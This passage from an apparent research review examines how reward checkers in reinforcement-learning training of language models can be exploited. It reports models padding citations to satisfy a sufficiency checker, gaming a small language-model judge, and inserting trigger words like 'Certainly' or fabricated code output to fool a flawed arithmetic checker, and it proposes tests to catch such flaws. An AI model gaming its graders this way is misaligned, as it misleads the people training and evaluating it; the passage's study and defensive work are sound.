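| All eight | 0.63 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Role, login status, purpose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.34 | 0 |

### Selection error

Selection error is the probability that a checker gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. It matters because GRPO compares each rollout's score with its group's average. A checker that scores every explanation 0.2 too low does no harm, since the average falls by the same amount.

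The four explanations above form six pairs. The answer-only checker scores all six pairs as ties, so its selection error is 3/6, or 0.5. The sufficiency checker scores the exact and padded explanations as a tie and wrongly ranks the padded one above the slightly incomplete one, so its selection error is 1.5/6, or 0.25. The recall-only checker has the same selection error as the sufficiency checker.

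Arunkumar and colleagues measured checkers' weaknesses before training, using 60 requests. For each request, software wrote six kinds of explanation of known quality: a correct one, one with half the reason, one citing every feature, one with no reasons, one with the wrong decision and one citing only irrelevant facts. This measurement used no trained model. They later repeated it on the rulebooks used in training and also calculated each checker's bias, which is its average score minus the true score. A checker is optimistic if its bias is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

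They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against each checker for 150 steps. The model had already learned to imitate another model's explanations, and its true score started at 0.731 on 96 requests from rulebooks that weren't in the training data. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Checker | Selection error, first test | Selection error, training rulebooks | Bias | True score after training |
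|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Answer-only | 0.504 | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Random errors, 15% | 0.143 | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors, 30% | 0.308 | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| One rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | not tested | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

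### Saturation, padding and noise

The exact reward raised the average to 0.871, so the model could learn the task. It learned almost nothing from the answer-only reward, because the prompt already contained the decision and nearly every explanation repeated it correctly and earned the full reward. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight rollouts had the same reward, which gave the model nothing to learn from. A search agent has to find its answer, so its rewards would normally take longer to become equal.

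Training with the sufficiency checker led the model to pad its explanations. Once a set of facts guarantees the decision, adding more can't remove the guarantee, and citing every fact always provides it. The average number of facts cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, out of a possible ten. With the exact reward, it fell to just under four in both runs. One late explanation cited the intern's role, lack of login, type of access and earlier violations, as well as the contents and destination of the email. Only three of its eight facts were relevant, and it received a score of 1 from the checker when its true score was 0.55.

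In the first of these runs, the checker's average score on the test requests was 0.940, although the true score had fallen to 0.667. A limit on length wouldn't have caught the padding, because the explanations became shorter as they cited more facts. The recall-only reward, which is optimistic for a different reason, also led to padding.

The random-error checkers were pessimistic, yet they did about as much damage. They misread whether an explanation had cited each fact, and with ten facts and a 15 per cent chance of error on each, about 80 per cent of explanations are misread somewhere. The claim that optimistic checkers are worse therefore holds only relative to selection error. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this relation:

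damage = slope × selection error × share of steps with unequal rewards

Damage is the final true score after training with the exact reward minus the final true score after training with the other checker. The formula's slope is 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the recall-only checker, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.193 × 0.5, or 0.17, and the actual damage was 0.18. For the answer-only checker, it gives 0.07, less than half the actual 0.16. The researchers fitted the formula after these runs finished, so the close match for the recall-only checker was not a prediction.

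The language-model judge did no measurable harm, but its task was unusually easy. It only had to identify which facts an explanation cited, and a program then compared those facts with the exact reasons. The judges in DR Tulu and CaRR must themselves assess whether a source supports a claim. The result also comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence that such judges are safe.

### The direction replicated, the size did not

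The team rewrote the training program with different software and repeated the experiment in eight set-ups, some with a second base model, Phi-3.5-mini. In all ten comparisons, the model trained on sufficiency had a lower true score and cited more facts than its counterpart trained on the exact reward. The gap in true score exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. The recall-only reward did more harm than the sufficiency reward in the matching set-up. The slope was again steeper for optimistic checkers than for pessimistic ones, though the ratio of the slopes could be anywhere from 1 to 10.5.

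The sufficiency reward did much less damage than in the original runs, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision or the amount of training explained the difference, and none did. The damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087 when Phi had more preparatory training. A model may need a certain level of skill before it can exploit a checker.

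So the measurements can indicate a risk of padding, but they can't predict how much it will lower quality. All the trained models had about 4 billion parameters. They explained artificial rulebooks, for which a program could list the relevant facts, but no such list exists for evidence on the open web.

A test on five real rulebooks also showed that F1, which combines precision and recall, can be high even when a model cites unnecessary facts. The model trained on sufficiency had the highest average F1 of the six compared, 0.779, although none of the differences between the models was statistically significant. It cited nearly all the facts that mattered, with a recall of 0.965, but its precision was only 0.702. A large share of the facts in a short rulebook matter, so citing all of them lowers F1 only slightly.

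### Padding without checker errors

A reward can encourage padding even when every judgement behind it is correct. As Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues found in *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), this happens when leaving out a relevant fact costs much more than adding an irrelevant one. Here the model couldn't see the rulebook. It had to find a minimal sufficient reason by submitting altered requests and by asking whether a set of facts was sufficient. Apart from a small charge for altered requests, the first reward was:

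reward = 0.15 for a properly submitted answer + 0.25 × recall + 0.15 × precision + 0.25 if sufficient + 0.20 if exactly minimal

Suppose exactly three of the ten facts are needed. Citing only those three earns 1. Citing two of them earns 0.47, while citing all ten earns 0.70, so a model that is unsure which facts matter should cite everything. Veri-R1's reward for listing evidence has the same imbalance. Within 25 training steps, the share of answers citing exactly the needed facts fell from 58 to 33 per cent, and the average number of unneeded facts rose from 0.5 to 2. The formula included precision but gave it too little weight.

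The researchers then reserved half of the reward for exactly minimal answers and deducted 0.05 for each surplus fact, which cut the reward for citing all ten facts to about 0.05. This removed the incentive to pad, but it didn't make the model reliably better. On new requests, 56 per cent of its answers were exactly minimal, compared with 53 per cent before this training. In a second run from a similar starting model, the share fell to 6 per cent. The reward also fell in that run, so the model wasn't gaming it.

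### Random errors and exploitable errors

Other research seems to suggest that a checker's accuracy matters little. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short programs and corrupted the results of the tests that determined its reward. In one version, they picked groups of rollouts at random and reversed every result in them. When each group had a 20 per cent chance of reversal, the final score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 per cent achieved with correct rewards, though the true loss could be as large as 2.9 points. At 30 per cent, the score fell by about 2 points.

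Reversing a whole group turns every advantage into its opposite. If this happens with probability p, then on average:

expected advantage = (1 − 2p) × correct advantage

At a 20 per cent error rate, the average update is 60 per cent as strong but still points in the right direction. Errors that affect rollouts separately can change how the rollouts in a group compare with each other, and these errors seemed to do more harm. With a 10 per cent chance of reversing each rollout's results, the model's best score was 86.4 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent with correct rewards.

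These errors are random and change each time the model is given a problem. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model's score peaked at 70.4 per cent, then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1 per cent. Each judge had only one run, and the judges differed in several ways, but the model appears to have gamed the smaller one.

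In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted persistent errors in an arithmetic checker. In one experiment, the checker accepted any solution that contained the word "Certainly", even if the answer was wrong. The model learned to open with that word and then mostly solved the problem properly, although its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the checker instead accepted any solution that contained "python", the model wrote code, made up the code's output and almost never got the right answer.

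The two outcomes differ because the words tend to appear in solutions of different quality. Egashira and colleagues calculate the average advantage that solutions containing a given phrase would get from a correct checker. If the phrase is common at the start of training and usually appears in worse solutions, rewarding it makes the model worse. If it usually appears in better solutions, accuracy tends to level off. Phrases that are rare and appear in worse solutions tend to disappear before they do much damage.

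They also found that a checker that makes fewer errors at the start can do more harm than one that makes more. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Another accepted them on only one side. The second checker accepted fewer wrong answers but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

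Wrongly rejecting good answers was less dangerous. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, though more slowly. By analogy, a citation checker that rejects good sources in an unusual format may waste training time. A checker that accepts a stock phrase as proof that a source supports a claim could teach the model to use that phrase everywhere.

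### Persistent errors that did little harm

Persistent errors don't always lead to gaming. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a widely used set of programming problems that has only about three tests per problem, so some wrong programs pass every time. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests and another with about a hundred extra tests per problem, and chose the main analysis in advance.

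After 400 steps, the original tests had given 8.37 points more reward, but the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems. The analysis ruled out a gap above 0.75 points with 95 per cent confidence. Zhang examined programs that seemed wrongly rewarded and found that about half were wrong. For the rest, the extra tests were usually at fault. The share of programs that seemed wrongly rewarded didn't grow during training, even when Zhang extended it to 800 steps with two other models.

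The untrained models already produced these wrong programs, and training doesn't seem to have taught them to look for more. The programs were ordinary mistakes with no common feature that a model could use to pass other tests. The trained models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones might still learn to exploit the weak tests.

Before training, Zhang had also sampled 16 programs per problem and recorded how often those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. That failure rate predicted where training would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. It didn't predict how much harm rewarding them would do, which was very little in this case.

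### Why an overall error rate predicts poorly

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Their starting point is a formula for a checker whose errors depend only on whether an answer is right:

average reward = false-acceptance rate + (1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate) × correct reward

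GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the first term. If both error rates are 20 per cent, right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones on average, but the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6. The policy can't make these errors more likely, so they mostly slow down learning.

The formula no longer applies when the errors depend on something the policy controls. Suppose a citation judge is right about every answer except those containing the phrase "as the source confirms", which it always accepts. If one answer in a thousand contains the phrase, the judge looks almost perfect. If training then leads the policy to use the phrase in every answer, the judge accepts them all. The same judge now has a different error rate because the policy writes different answers.

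The evidence for this account comes mainly from mathematics and programming. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers used for agents, but no studies that tested how those checkers' errors affect agents trained with them.

### Building a useful test

An ordinary accuracy test can miss the errors that a model will learn to exploit during training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, gave a small language model extra training to recognize correct mathematical answers. On a fixed set of difficult cases, its recall rose from 49 to 62 per cent and its precision from 68 to 73 per cent. But when they used this checker to train a second model, the second model learned to exploit the checker's errors. Its best average score was 55.6 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent when the checker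 hadn't had the extra training. In separate tests, meaningless text such as empty characters could fool checkers of this kind.

A better test uses cases of known quality, including the tricks that a policy might discover. For a search agent, a designer can start with questions for which someone has marked the supporting passages, then write several versions of each answer:

- every claim cites the passage that supports it;
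- one claim has no citation;
- every claim cites everything the agent retrieved;
- the citations are on the right topic but don't support the claims;
- the answer is wrong but looks well sourced;
- the answer is empty, or consists of stock phrases about how reliable its sources are.

The designer ranks the versions, scores them with the complete reward formula, and counts how often a worse version ties with or beats a better one. Each kind of flaw should be counted separately, because a low average error rate can hide the fact that a checker always accepts padding. The direction of the errors also matters, because a checker that sometimes rejects good evidence will slow training, while one that reliably accepts a trick the policy can perform may teach the policy that trick. This test would have exposed the padding that DR Tulu's citation reward allows.

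If padded answers score too well, the reward needs a precision term that judges each citation separately, or a penalty for each superfluous one. The designer then has to run the test again, since both the first reward in *Procedure without Judgment* and the F1 score on real rulebooks included precision and still scored padded answers too high. It also helps to score some of the untrained agent's rollouts, as Zhang did with programs. This can reveal common mistakes missing from the test and show how often all the rollouts in a group would get the same reward.

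Passing the test doesn't make a checker safe throughout training, because the policy will later write answers the test didn't cover. Designers therefore need to repeat the measurement on new rollouts and have a more reliable checker, or people, grade a sample. Using the better checker for some of the training can also help. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect checker on one training step in ten was mostly enough when the faulty checker had only made accuracy level off. When the faulty checker had made accuracy collapse, they needed the perfect one on every second step, and even then the model kept using the word that fooled the faulty checker.
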